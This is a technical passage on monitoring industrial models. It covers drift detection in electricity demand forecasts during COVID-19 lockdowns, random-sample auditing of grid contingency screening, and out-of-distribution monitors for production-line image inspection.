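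PJM's figures for Monday 16 March, reported in T&D World's *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day*, illustrate how much such corrections can help. PJM would normally have expected demand of about 100,000 MW. It lowered the forecast to 94,500 MW, and actual demand was about 95,500 MW. The usual forecast would have been 4.7% too high, an error similar to the French model's, while the corrected forecast was only about 1% too low.

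Great Britain's operator met its demand forecast target in April and May but missed it in June, July and August. In August its mean error was 510 MW against a benchmark of 447 MW, according to the trade publication Current±. That benchmark was unusually strict because August demand had been stable and easy to forecast in the previous three years, so the miss may be due as much to the benchmark as to the forecast.

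In New England, demand was below the expected level through May but above it in June and July, when air conditioning ran in homes that would normally have been empty. ISO New England (2020) also cites the limited reopening of businesses as a cause of the increase. Subtracting 4% from every prediction from April onward would have made the summer forecasts worse.

### Ordinary inputs and a changed relation

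The French model's inputs are the day of the week, the time of year, whether summer time is in force, several versions of the temperature, and the demand one day and one week earlier. The first full day of the French lockdown was a Wednesday in March. A lockdown does not change the calendar or the weather, so a test that compared the calendar and weather inputs with the training data would not have detected it. The lockdown changed the demand that went with a given date and temperature, so it is a case of concept drift.

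Weather can mislead investigators. When PJM compared demand from 14 to 24 March with the previous five years, half of the days were warmer than usual, including those with the largest drops. Warm weather in March reduces heating, so it accounted for some of the drop. An alarm about mild weather on those days would have been correct but would not have identified the lockdown as a cause.

The inputs for earlier demand did change once the lockdown began. Testing each input separately might still have missed the change, because French weekdays under lockdown resembled Saturdays, and the training data contain hundreds of Saturdays. A detector that checks how variables relate to each other, like the squared prediction error used in chemical plants, would have had a better chance of flagging Saturday-like demand on a Tuesday as unusual.

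Even with yesterday's demand as an input, the model kept predicting too much because it had learned the usual change from one day to the next. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose demand at 8 a.m. is normally 50 GW on Sunday and 60 GW on Monday, so the model learns to multiply Sunday's demand by 1.2. Under lockdown, Sunday's demand falls to 46 GW and the model predicts 55.2 GW for Monday, but most offices stay closed and actual demand is 49 GW.

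When Obst and colleagues let the forecasting model adjust to lockdown data, the weight on the previous day's demand fell for working days, most of all for Mondays. It rose for Saturdays because Friday's demand was now already low.

### Monitoring errors with CUSUM

Comparing forecasts with metered demand can reveal a change even when the model's inputs look ordinary. A forecast can also miss because the weather forecast was wrong, so several operators first removed that source of error by rerunning the model with the actual weather, which is called a backcast. CAISO's *COVID-19 Impacts to California ISO Load & Markets* (2020) attributes the remaining error to the stay-at-home order because the error was outside the model's normal range. California's weekday demand was 2.4% below the backcast on average, and up to 5% below it in peak hours.

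A limit on each error is enough for a large change. For a smaller one, it helps to add up the evidence, which is the idea of the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The engineer first subtracts the usual average error from each new error and divides by the usual standard deviation. The result *e* is about zero on average while nothing has changed. With errors defined as forecast minus actual demand, the rule is

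*S<sub>t</sub>* = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *e<sub>t</sub>* − *k*),

with an alarm when *S* exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* pulls the sum back towards zero, so ordinary errors do not accumulate, and the maximum prevents a long run of good results from building up credit that would delay a later alarm. Engineers usually set *k* to half the shift they want to detect.

Suppose *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, and the model starts to overpredict by one standard deviation. The average *e* is now 1, so *S* grows by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per step on average. It reaches 5 and triggers the alarm after about ten steps, somewhat earlier or later depending on noise. This table compares the rule with a simple limit of three standard deviations on each error, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

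| Shift in the error (standard deviations) | Average steps to an alarm, CUSUM | Average steps to an alarm, single-error limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | about 940 | about 740 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 161 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 |

CUSUM gives slightly fewer false alarms and detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast, but it has no advantage for very large shifts. The total delay also includes the wait for the true values. With one error a day, CUSUM takes about ten days to detect a shift of one standard deviation. If the true values come from monthly meter readings, it takes most of a year.

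CUSUM would have detected the French lockdown easily. The model's typical error was 1,085 MW before the lockdown and 3,005 MW on 16 and 17 March. If nearly all of the later error was over-prediction, each daily *e* was about 2.8 and *S* would have passed 5 on the third day. By then everyone knew about the lockdown from the news. CUSUM is more useful for changes that nobody announces, such as scale building up in a condenser.

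This rule detects only over-prediction. A second sum, with −*e* in place of *e*, detects under-prediction, and New England would have needed it by June. Obst and colleagues also found that their model's errors were correlated over time, which makes false alarms more frequent than the table suggests. Averaging each day's 48 half-hourly errors into one reduces this problem. An engineer can set *h* by running the rule on past years in which nothing went wrong.

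Two related tests are useful when the normal error isn't known in advance. Page-Hinkley compares each error with the running average of all errors so far, adds up the differences minus a small tolerance, and raises an alarm when the sum climbs far enough above its lowest point. ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors and looks for a split where the older and newer averages differ by more than chance would explain. If it finds one, it discards the older part. But both tests use a reference that moves with the data, so they may miss a sufficiently slow drift. A fixed reference from a period of known good operation is probably safer for an audit.

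### How much error adaptation removed

A monitor finds a problem and leaves the forecast as it was. Obst and colleagues tried several ways of repairing it. Their results, as average errors in per cent, are:

| Method | 1 Sept to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, unchanged | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| More weight on recent data | 1.26 | 3.94 | 1.97 |
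| Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter with a break on 16 March | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuning on French lockdown data | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Correction learned from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Weighted combination of forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The Kalman filter keeps the shape of the model's curves and changes only how strongly each one counts. If *f(x<sub>t</sub>)* is the list of the model's terms for day *t* and *θ<sub>t</sub>* the list of their weights, the filter assumes

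*y<sub>t</sub>* = *θ<sub>t</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*f(x<sub>t</sub>)* + *ε<sub>t</sub>*, and *θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *θ<sub>t</sub>* + *η<sub>t</sub>*,

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is demand, *ε<sub>t</sub>* is noise and *η<sub>t</sub>* is a random change in the weights. After each day it moves the weights in proportion to the error it has just made. The assumed variance of *η*, called *Q*, sets how large these moves are. A large *Q* lets the model react quickly to a real change but also makes it follow noise in stable periods.

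Obst and colleagues avoided this trade-off by making *Q* very large for a single step at the start of the lockdown. This reduced the first month's remaining error by about a quarter, from 3.66% to 2.73%, but it required giving the filter the date of the change. That is harder for sensor drift than for a lockdown, because nobody knows the date on which a sensor began to drift, and a CUSUM alarm could supply only a late estimate.

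Fine-tuning starts from the old coefficients and takes between 50 and 100 small steps towards values that fit the lockdown data better. It needs some days of lockdown data, so Obst and colleagues also used data from Italy, where the lockdown began a week earlier. They fine-tuned a similar model on Italian demand, scaled the change in its coefficients to the size of the French grid and added it to the French model. On the first two days, this reduced the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 MW, while the Kalman filter with a break reduced it only to 2,674 MW. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and from mid-April the model with the Italian correction had about twice the error of the unchanged model.

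The combination averages all the forecasts and gives more weight to those that have recently helped. One of its members is the original model with every day treated as a Saturday. By itself, that model had an error of 6.09% in the first month, but it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much, so including it lowered the combined error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

Obst and colleagues describe the adapted forecasts as close to pre-pandemic accuracy, which is fair for the second period, when the combination removed over 90% of the extra error. In the first month it removed about two thirds, and the error was still twice its pre-lockdown level. The tests were also done in hindsight, on a change whose date and cause were known.

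Forecasting was harder for operators working in real time. Chadalavada reported in April 2020 that New England could not train its models on loads from before the outbreak and would use loads observed during it. Slides by Alonge and Edelson (2020), in *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*, show that New York's operator ran a separate "COVID model" and compared its errors with those of its production model. A research manager told Tomich that such models catch up fairly quickly, but MISO's staff said that conditions changed again each time staff had learned the new pattern. They also worried that models adapted to falling demand would underpredict once businesses reopened. New England's average error was hardly lower in May than in March, even with daily manual corrections.

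### When a model learns a fault as normal

The main objection to constant adaptation is that the model can also learn a fault. The same objection applied to BCOOLER's daily retraining and the hotel's refitted baseline. If a meter starts to miss 3% of demand, an adaptive forecaster learns the lower figure just as it would if a factory had closed.

A model that adapts to a change can prevent CUSUM from detecting it. If the model closes 10% of the remaining gap every day, a sudden shift of one standard deviation produces an average error of 1 on the first day, then 0.9, 0.81 and so on. With *k* = 0.5, and ignoring noise, the sum rises to about 1.7 in a week and then falls, so it never comes near the limit of 5. With an unchanged model, it would reach that limit in about ten days. Slow drift is even harder to detect. If the true relation moves by 0.02 standard deviations a day, the model stays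 about 0.2 behind. This is less than *k*, so the errors do not accumulate, even though the relation moves by about seven standard deviations in a year.

Operators disagreed about whether to train their models on pandemic data. New England did, whereas RTO Insider's *PJM Staff Ponder Pandemic Effect on Load Forecast* reports that PJM was trying to keep its near-term algorithm from using the data. For the long-term forecast, PJM listed three options in October 2020: leave out the pandemic load data, add variables to reduce its influence, or do nothing. The right choice depends on how long the change in demand will last, which operators cannot determine from the load data.

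One reply to the objection is that a forecaster has to predict actual demand, whatever its cause. If EDF had refused to adapt, its error would have stayed at 4.83% when 2.54% was possible. This reply is convincing for the forecast as long as the meters are right. It is less convincing for a chiller controller, where the "new normal" may be a dirty condenser that someone should clean.

A better response is to keep updating one model and freeze another, like the saved copy that an auditor of BCOOLER would need. New England's forecasters use nearly a dozen models. ISO New England's *ISO-NE produces weekly analysis of estimated impact of COVID-19 on consumer demand* reports that they stopped giving one of these models new data when the pandemic measures began. Each week they ran it with the actual weather and compared the result with actual demand. CUSUM would work on the frozen model's errors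 as it does in the table, because those errors don't shrink while the other models learn.

Frozen models, which are no longer retrained, go out of date. New York's grid operator, NYISO (2020), fitted its backcast models only on data through February and notes that they don't capture demand's most recent response to weather. By summer, a gap between such a model and actual demand could come from the pandemic or from newer air conditioners. Keeping several frozen copies of different ages would help show when a change occurred and would take little effort.

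An auditor can also examine which parts of a model changed during adaptation. In the French model, fine-tuning noticeably changed only the coefficients on earlier demand. A sensible explanation is that days under lockdown were much alike. A change in the temperature curve would have been a reason to check the thermometers. This method works with a few dozen coefficients that have clear meanings, but would be much harder with a neural network.

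Even a frozen model reveals only the size of the gap between forecast and actual demand, not its cause. In March 2020 PJM could not tell how much commercial demand had moved into homes, because its meters measure only the net load. An auditor needs evidence from outside the forecast, such as the factory's bill or a second meter on the same line, to tell a closed factory from a failed meter.

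## Random audits of power grid contingency screening

Grid operators rely on predictions of what would happen if a particular line failed. Unlike demand forecasts, which can be checked against meter readings within hours, most of these predictions go untested because most lines do not fail on a given day. An auditor can recompute a random sample of them with a slower, more accurate method, then use simple statistics to put an upper bound on how many of the others are wrong.

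### The N-1 rule

A power grid has to survive the loss of any one of its N elements, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call such a loss a contingency, and the outage of a single line is a common kind. Under the European Union's definition of this N-1 rule, the remaining elements must be able to cope with the loss without violating operational security limits.

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a training simulator. Two parallel lines each carry about 70% of the power they can carry without overheating, and a third is out of service. If one of the two fails, the other has to carry about 140%. Protective equipment would then disconnect it, and its power would move to other lines, which might also overload. Neither line exceeds its limit before the failure, so a check of the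 measured flows finds no problem. The operator has to calculate the effect of the failure and reduce the flow before it happens.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* requires operators to analyse contingencies at least every 15 minutes. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America, requires an assessment at least every 30 minutes. Most American operators run one every five minutes, according to Anderson and colleagues.

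### Fast screening and its errors

The accurate method is a full AC power-flow calculation, which solves the equations for voltage and power throughout the grid with the failed element removed. A faster method assumes that the power from a failed line always divides among the other lines in the same proportions. If *f<sub>l</sub>* is the present flow on line *l* and *f<sub>i</sub>* the flow on the line that fails, the estimated new flow on line *l* is

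*f<sub>l</sub>* + *d<sub>li</sub>f<sub>i</sub>*,

where *d<sub>li</sub>* is the share of the lost flow that moves to line *l*. Suppose a line carrying 200 MW fails and 40% of its flow moves to a line that already carries 150 MW. The estimate is 230 MW, which is an overload if the limit is 220 MW. A screening program makes this estimate for every line and every outage, and runs the full calculation only on outages that look dangerous.

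The formula leaves out changes in voltage and in reactive power, which does no useful work but still heats the lines. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lower the voltage around them, so the errors are probably largest when the grid is under stress.

Operators do not always need screening, because they can sometimes solve every contingency in full. Anderson and colleagues report that each run for a large territory such as the western United States may solve more than 9,000 contingencies individually. Screening is needed more when an automatic controller compares many possible actions before choosing one. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports about 12 milliseconds per full calculation on a test grid with 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Checking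 all of the roughly 268 outages takes about 3 seconds, so checking them for 100 candidate actions one after another would take more than five minutes.

A new controller can also make the fast method less reliable, through feedback-induced shift. Manoharan simulated two controllers on the 300-bus grid with the same heavy loads. One shared out generation in proportion, as the grid's past operator had done, and the other minimised generation cost without considering outages. Under the cheaper plan, 61% of outages would overload a line, compared with 30% under the proportional plan. A screening threshold set using data from the old controller would now apply to a grid that operates very differently.

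### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a standard way to set a threshold from past errors. Suppose an engineer has a demand forecast's errors on 99 past days outside its training data, and the 90th smallest error is 800 MW. If the next day is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 days is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being at most 800 MW. This guarantee holds for any forecasting model, but not if a lockdown makes the next day unlike the others.

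Manoharan tested a similar static threshold for skipping outages, set at the highest score at which no more than 15% of the skipped outages in past data would overload a line. The threshold worked on the 300-bus grid, but on the grids with 118 and 1,354 buses, violation rates among the skipped outages reached 50 to 86% when the load increased. The scores looked the same as before the increase, but an outage with a given score was much more likely to cause an overload.

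Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method that adjusts to such changes. It updates the error level *α<sub>t</sub>* that it uses to set each prediction interval:

*α*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *α<sub>t</sub>* + *γ*(*α* − err<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *α* is the target error rate and err<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With *α* = 0.1 and the step *γ* = 0.005 that they used, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and widens the next interval. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

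Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error rate approaches the target however the data change. With these settings and a starting level of 0.1, the average over *T* steps is within 181/*T* of the target. A daily forecast must therefore run for about five years before the proof guarantees an average within 10 percentage points of the target. In practice the method did much better. On share prices, it stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed threshold failed.

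On the 118- and 1,354-bus grids, however, the adaptive threshold also exceeded the 15% budget. On the largest grid under heavy load, 97% of the outages that would cause an overload had scores that predicted no overload. Any threshold that skips the safest-looking outages skips these too, and Manoharan found that the violation rate could not fall below about 50%.

This does not contradict the proof, which requires a setting at which errors are impossible. A forecaster can always reach such a setting by widening the interval until it includes every value. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) states that, for a related method, the prediction sets must expand or contract as the level changes. The equivalent in screening is to skip no contingencies, which is safe but saves no work.

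The adaptive method also needs to know the outcome of each decision. Researchers can find these outcomes in a simulation by solving every outage, but control room operators cannot know whether a skipped outage would have caused an overload unless someone runs the full calculation anyway.

A correct long-run average may not help an operator who has to act now. An error rate of zero for nine hours and 100% in the tenth averages 10%. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that, for stable data, forcing the average very close to its target can also make individual decisions less accurate. By chance, even a perfectly calibrated method's average over *T* steps typically differs from the target by an amount proportional to 1/√*T*. A rule that requires less variation has to keep moving the threshold away from its best value to compensate for earlier chance deviations.

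### Audited Selective Verification

Manoharan's alternative uses the score only to decide where to save work. Each time a controller proposes an operating point, meaning a particular setting of generation, load and connections, the program follows these steps:

1. It scores every outage with the fast method. The score is the worst overload that the fast method predicts on any line.
2. It draws a random sample in which every outage has the same chance of selection, whatever its score.
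3. It runs the full power-flow calculation on each outage in the sample and records whether any line would exceed its thermal limit.
4. It tests a series of growing skip sets, each containing all the outages below some score. From the sampled outages in each set, it computes the Clopper-Pearson limit, a standard upper confidence limit for a rate. It accepts the set if this limit is within the budget, the highest violation rate that the operator will tolerate. It stops at the first set that fails and keeps the last one that passed.
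5. It runs the full calculation on every outage above the chosen threshold and trusts the unsampled outages below it.

In an invented example, a grid has 1,000 possible outages and the program samples 200 of them. The budget is 5% and the confidence level is 95%.

| Skip set | Sampled outages in the set | Violations found | Upper limit on the violation rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 lowest scores | 80 | 0 | 3.7% | Accept |
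| 500 lowest scores | 100 | 1 | 4.7% | Accept |
| 600 lowest scores | 120 | 3 | 6.3% | Stop |
| 800 lowest scores | 160 | 3 | 4.8% | Not tested |

The program has already solved 200 sampled outages, including 100 of the 500 with the lowest scores. It skips the other 400 low-scoring outages based on their scores, and solves the 400 unsampled outages above the threshold. This brings the total to 600 full calculations, 40% fewer than solving all 1,000 outages.

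The set of 800 would have passed, but the program never tests it. If the program tested every set and kept the largest that passed, it would have many chances to accept an over-budget set through a lucky sample. Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, so the program can make a mistake only by accepting the first set in the sequence that is truly over budget. The chance of this is at most 5%.

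Manoharan's written procedure starts with the lowest score, so its first skip set usually contains a single outage. One check can't support a bound of 5%, so a program that followed the procedure literally would stop immediately and verify every outage. The program has to start with a larger set. *Learn then Test* (2021), the source of the testing procedure, lets the engineer fix starting points beforehand, such as the 400 lowest scores. If there are several, each has to meet a stricter test.

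### Why the sample is enough

The bound depends on the random draw, so it holds even if the score is useless or systematically wrong. The scores determine which outages are in a skip set before anyone knows the results of the full calculations. If more than 5% of the outages in that set would cause an overload, the chance that 59 random draws from it include none of them is below 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.9%.

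A poor score slows the screening. If it places dangerous outages among those that look safe, the sample finds some of them, the skip set fails its test, and the program runs more full calculations. If the score is useless, the program may have to solve every outage. The method also doesn't assume that today's grid resembles yesterday's, because it samples outages at the operating point that the controller has just proposed.

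The audit has to sample outages without regard to their scores, because a sample of the outages that look most dangerous would contain few of those that the score wrongly rates as safe. Manoharan's guarantee also assumes that the operating point is fixed before the sample is drawn. A controller that saw the sample first could choose an operating point at which just the sampled outages were harmless.

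The bound covers the whole skip set, including the outages the program has already checked. In the example, 5% of 500 is 25 outages. All 25 could be among the 400 unchecked outages, so the bound for those 400 is 25/400, or 6.25%. In general, the bound for the unchecked outages is *α*/(1 − *f*), where *α* is the budget and *f* is the sampled fraction of the skip set.

### How many checks a bound needs

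If a fraction *p* of the outages in a skip set cause violations, the chance that *n* random checks find none is about (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the *p* for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

The limit is 14.6% with 19 checks, 4.95% with 59, and just under 1% with 299. These counts cover only checks within the skip set, so the whole sample has to be larger.

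If the checks find one violation, the limit is the *p* for which the chance of finding at most one is 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 0.05.

| Budget | Checks needed with no violation | Limit if one of those checks finds a violation | Checks needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 22.6% | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 7.8% | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 1.6% | 473 |

One violation raises the limit by more than half and the number of checks needed by about the same proportion. If an operator plans 59 checks, finds a violation and keeps sampling until the limit falls below 5%, the 95% confidence no longer holds, because the extra sampling adds chances to pass by luck. Manoharan's program allows for this by fixing eight possible sample sizes in advance and dividing the permitted chance of error by eight. At the 90% confidence used in the experiments, this raises the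 minimum for a 15% budget from 15 clean checks to 27.

The confidence level also applies to each operating point separately. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a 5% chance of error at each one allows about 14 decisions a day on which the skip set exceeds the budget. To be 95% confident about the whole day, the program would have to divide the chance of error by 288, which would raise the number of clean checks needed per decision from 59 to 169 for a 5% budget.

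### Tests on three simulated grids

Manoharan tested the method on three public grid models, mostly with a budget of 15% and a confidence level of 90%. The results for single operating points were:

| Grid | Outages considered | Share that would overload a line | Full calculations used | Violation rate among trusted outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 173 | 63% | 71% | 1.2% |
| 300 buses | about 268 | 4% | 25% | 0.5% |
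| 1,354 buses | about 1,749 | 34% | 47% | 1.1% |

The program therefore avoided between 29% and 75% of the full calculations. It could hardly have avoided more on the 118-bus grid, because it had to run them for nearly all of the 63% of outages that were dangerous, as well as for the random sample. Manoharan gives a figure of 23% for the largest grid, but this can't be right if a third of the outages there are dangerous and the program trusted almost none of them.

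A stricter budget requires solving more outages. At 5%, the program had to solve every outage on the 118-bus grid, 37% of them on the 300-bus grid and 53% on the largest grid. At 1%, it saved work only on the largest grid, because the others have too few outages to supply anything close to 299 clean checks. Pooling outages from several operating points gives larger samples, but the bound then covers the whole group and could hide one bad operating point.

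To test the confidence level, Manoharan randomly divided the simulated outages into groups of about 1,000, using forty different shuffles. The violation rate among trusted outages exceeded 15% in 5.8% of the groups on the 118-bus grid and in none on the other two grids. The confidence level permits this in up to 10% of groups. The thousands of groups are not independent tests because the shuffles reuse the same outages, but the mathematical proof does not depend on this experiment.

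Conventional screens did badly on the largest grid. A program that skipped every outage with no predicted overload had a violation rate of 33.5%, and adding a 10% safety margin did not change this. With or without the margin, it ran the full calculation on only 1% of outages. Checking the highest-scoring outages instead, with as many full calculations as the audited method used, lowered the rate to 6.8%. That is within the budget, but the operator would have needed a random sample to know that, or to know how many outages to check.

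Manoharan describes this comparison as a test of controller-induced shift, but explains that every experiment before the two-controller one changed the load instead. In the two-controller experiment, a threshold from the old controller's data let the violation rate rise to 16.6%, only slightly over the 15% budget. The audited method kept the rate at 4.3% but had to solve 84% of the outages, so it skipped only 16%. The evidence that static thresholds fail badly therefore comes from heavier loads, while only one experiment tested a change of controller, and the failure there was much smaller.

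### Limits of the guarantee

The method bounds the rate of dangerous outages but does not show that any particular outage is safe. This matters because a single outage can start a chain of failures, and because a real grid should have very few dangerous outages. On a list of 9,000 outages, a budget of 1% allows 90 dangerous ones. A budget of 0.1% still allows 9 and, by the formula above, requires 2,995 checks that find no dangerous outage, or somewhat fewer if the calculation accounts for the list's finite length. If exactly one outage is dangerous, a random sample has to contain 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of finding it.

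The European Commission's regulation also requires operators to simulate each contingency on their list. Manoharan accepts that the method can't replace a full check where the rules require one, and suggests always verifying the outages with the worst consequences. The method seems most useful for comparing a controller's candidate actions between full checks.

The bound covers only thermal limits. Operators must also keep voltages within limits, and the same regulation lists voltage and short-circuit current alongside thermal ratings. The full calculation already computes voltages, so Manoharan expects voltage limits to be easy to add, but has not tested this.

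The experiments also exclude outages for which the full calculation finds no solution, about 5% of the list on the 300-bus grid. Manoharan treats these as cases where the outage cuts off part of the network. Anderson and colleagues report that control room operators treat an unsolved case as a possible voltage collapse until an engineer investigates it. Counting all of these cases as violations left the result on the 300-bus grid within budget, but someone would still have to examine them in live use.

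The guarantee assumes that the full model is correct. If the model shows a switch as closed when it is open, the fast and full methods can both miss the same overload, and no amount of sampling will reveal it. The full calculation also describes only the steady state after an outage, so it misses cases where the grid becomes unstable before reaching that state.

All the results come from simulation, and the new controller in the two-controller test was a conventional optimisation program. The proof covers any controller that produces an operating point, including a learned one. Manoharan did not test a learned controller, so nobody knows how much work the method would save with one. Anderson and colleagues found that control rooms used few, if any, learned tools for contingency analysis itself, because the grid's layout changes so often that valid training data are hard to produce.

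### Full checks in other plants

A random audit needs a list of cases to draw from and a slower, trustworthy way to check each one. Fusion research has both. Learned models estimate in milliseconds whether the edge of the hot plasma in a fusion machine will be stable, and a much slower physics program can check their estimates. Vakhshouri (2026), in *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, uses out-of-distribution alarms to send doubtful cases to the physics program. One model from elsewhere ranked the test cases backwards, and its alarm correctly flagged them. But such an alarm will miss a case that looks familiar and has a wrong answer. Random checks of the accepted cases would show how common these errors are.

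Random audits would also suit instruments in a building. If a site has 1,000 thermometers, a technician can check 59 of them at random against a calibrated one. If none of the 59 is wrong by more than 0.5 °C, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the thermometers are wrong by more than that. The technician must not choose the ones easiest to reach. A thermometer whose reading controls the whole plant, such as the master thermometer in the BCOOLER trials, needs its own regular check, just as the most serious outages do.

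A chemical plant can have a laboratory check the purity of random product samples, but the laboratory can't tell whether the column used too much steam to make them. Energy waste is the hardest to audit this way because, as in the hotel, nobody can rerun the same five minutes with different settings.

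## Unfamiliar images in production line inspection

Many factories photograph every part they make and use a learned model to determine which ones to reject. Inspectors can check the model's decision by examining the part itself, but they have time to recheck only a few of the thousands made each day. Engineers therefore also build monitors that use the image alone to assess whether the model should be trusted.

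### From photograph to rejected part

In a typical installation, a part passes a sensor that triggers a flash and a camera. The model turns the photograph into a defect score, and if the score is above a threshold, an air jet or a pusher moves the part into a reject bin. A missed defect goes to the customer, and a false reject wastes a good part. *Automated Visual Inspection*, which advises drug makers, warns that machines may reject containers because of air bubbles. Some companies have staff inspect the rejected containers again, but they may then release a defective one.

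Mascha (2023), in *VMLC*, describes a model that inspects laser welds on a busy production line at the lighting company Osram, on a machine more than ten years old. The earlier image-processing software had rejected good parts and missed defects, partly because the metal reflects light. Osram replaced it with a neural network trained on about 14,700 labelled photographs, about 4% of which showed defects. The network performed much better, but on the live line it misclassified defects missing from the training data, such as two weld beads at once. It also had trouble when mechanical variation moved the weld off-centre in the image.

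Neither problem breaks a written rule, because the camera still delivers an image of the right size and the model still returns a decision. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) lists lighting, temperature, humidity, worn tools and new batches of material among the things that gradually change the appearance of good parts. For example, a new supplier's metal may be shinier. *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing* (2025) notes that a revised product may have a slightly different shape, texture or coating.

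The effect on accuracy varies widely. When *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced only the background in a standard set of inspection photographs, the scores of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that mixed lighting cut one detector's score for locating defects by 51.1%. But in *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), overexposure slightly improved how well two versions of a recent model told good objects from defective ones, by 0.7 and 1.1 points, while a different change in lighting lowered their scores by 5.1 and 1.7 points. That test had only 4 to 12 normal images for each object and lighting condition, so small differences are weak evidence.

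### How to score an unfamiliar image

Most monitors reduce an image to one number that should be high when the image is unlike the training data. Many use the inspection network's own features, a list of numbers *z* that one of its later layers computes from the image.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far *z* lies from the average training image, allowing for the directions in which the features normally vary:

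*D*² = (*z − μ*)<sup>T</sup>*Σ*<sup>−1</sup>(*z − μ*),

where *μ* is the mean of the training features and *Σ* is their covariance matrix. This is the T² used in chemical plants, with every direction kept.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from *z* to the *k*-th closest training image, for example the fifth. It takes more memory, but it works better when images of good parts form separate groups, such as one for each of three cameras, because the average of the groups may not resemble any of them.

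Reconstruction error measures how much an image *x* differs from *x̂*, an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The simplest version is ‖*x − x̂*‖², which resembles the squared prediction error used in chemical plants. Engineers train the autoencoder only on familiar images, so it usually reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly.

Classifier confidence needs no additional model. The inspection network computes a number *l<sub>i</sub>* for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities:

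*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*l<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*l<sub>j</sub>*).

The score is 1 minus the largest probability. A related score, the energy, is −log Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*l<sub>j</sub>*), where *l<sub>j</sub>* is the logit for class *j*. In an invented example, a familiar weld has logits of 10 for "good" and 6 for "defect", while an unfamiliar one has 4 and 0. The largest probability is 98.2% for both welds because it depends only on the difference between the two logits. The energies are −10.0 and −4.0, so a monitor that uses energy can distinguish the welds.

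*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises scores based on a classifier's features or confidence. Uncertainty does not mean that an image is unfamiliar, since a model may be unsure about a borderline weld even if its training data contain hundreds like it. A large distance between features does not prove unfamiliarity either. A small distance can be falsely reassuring, because a network that learned only to separate good welds from bad ones may ignore anything else odd in the picture. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not solve the problem.

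### Missed cases and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also flags more familiar ones. This table assumes that the scores of familiar images are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of unfamiliar images have mean 2 and the same standard deviation.

| Threshold | Familiar images flagged | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|
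| 1.28 | 10% | 24% |
| 1.88 | 3% | 45% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 86% |

An engineer can use ordinary production images to estimate the share of familiar images that are flagged. Estimating the share of unfamiliar images that are missed requires examples of them, which a new line may not have.

Real scores can overlap even more. *TERMon* (2026) reports a test of a Mahalanobis detector on a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary photographs, the detector flagged 4.9% of photographs of house numbers, which are nothing like the training data. Some ordinary photographs are hard to classify, and the model's uncertain responses to them resemble its responses to house numbers.

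A lasting change is easier to detect because it affects every image. The monitor in *TERMon* flagged 13.6% of the house numbers and 1.03% of the ordinary images. A single flag is weak evidence, but a batch of 200 images would produce on average about 27 flags if all were house numbers and about 2 if all were ordinary, a difference that is easy to see.

### A control chart for weld images

Mascha's monitor checks both single images and batches. It uses reconstruction error, computed with a structural similarity index that compares small regions of the image and so responds more strongly to small details. Two limits come from the scores of the training images:

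- The specification limit applies to each image. If the score is above the limit, which was the 97th percentile in the tests, the system discards the model's decision. An expert labels the image, and the system stores it for retraining.
- The upper control limit applies to the average score of a batch. It is *μ* + 3*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of such averages in normal operation. If a batch exceeds it, someone recalibrates the camera or repairs the machine. If this happens again too soon after a repair, or if the store of labelled images is full, engineers retrain the system.

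The batch averages go on a control chart, a graph of a measurement over time with its limits drawn in. Factories have used these charts for decades, so operators already know how to respond to them.

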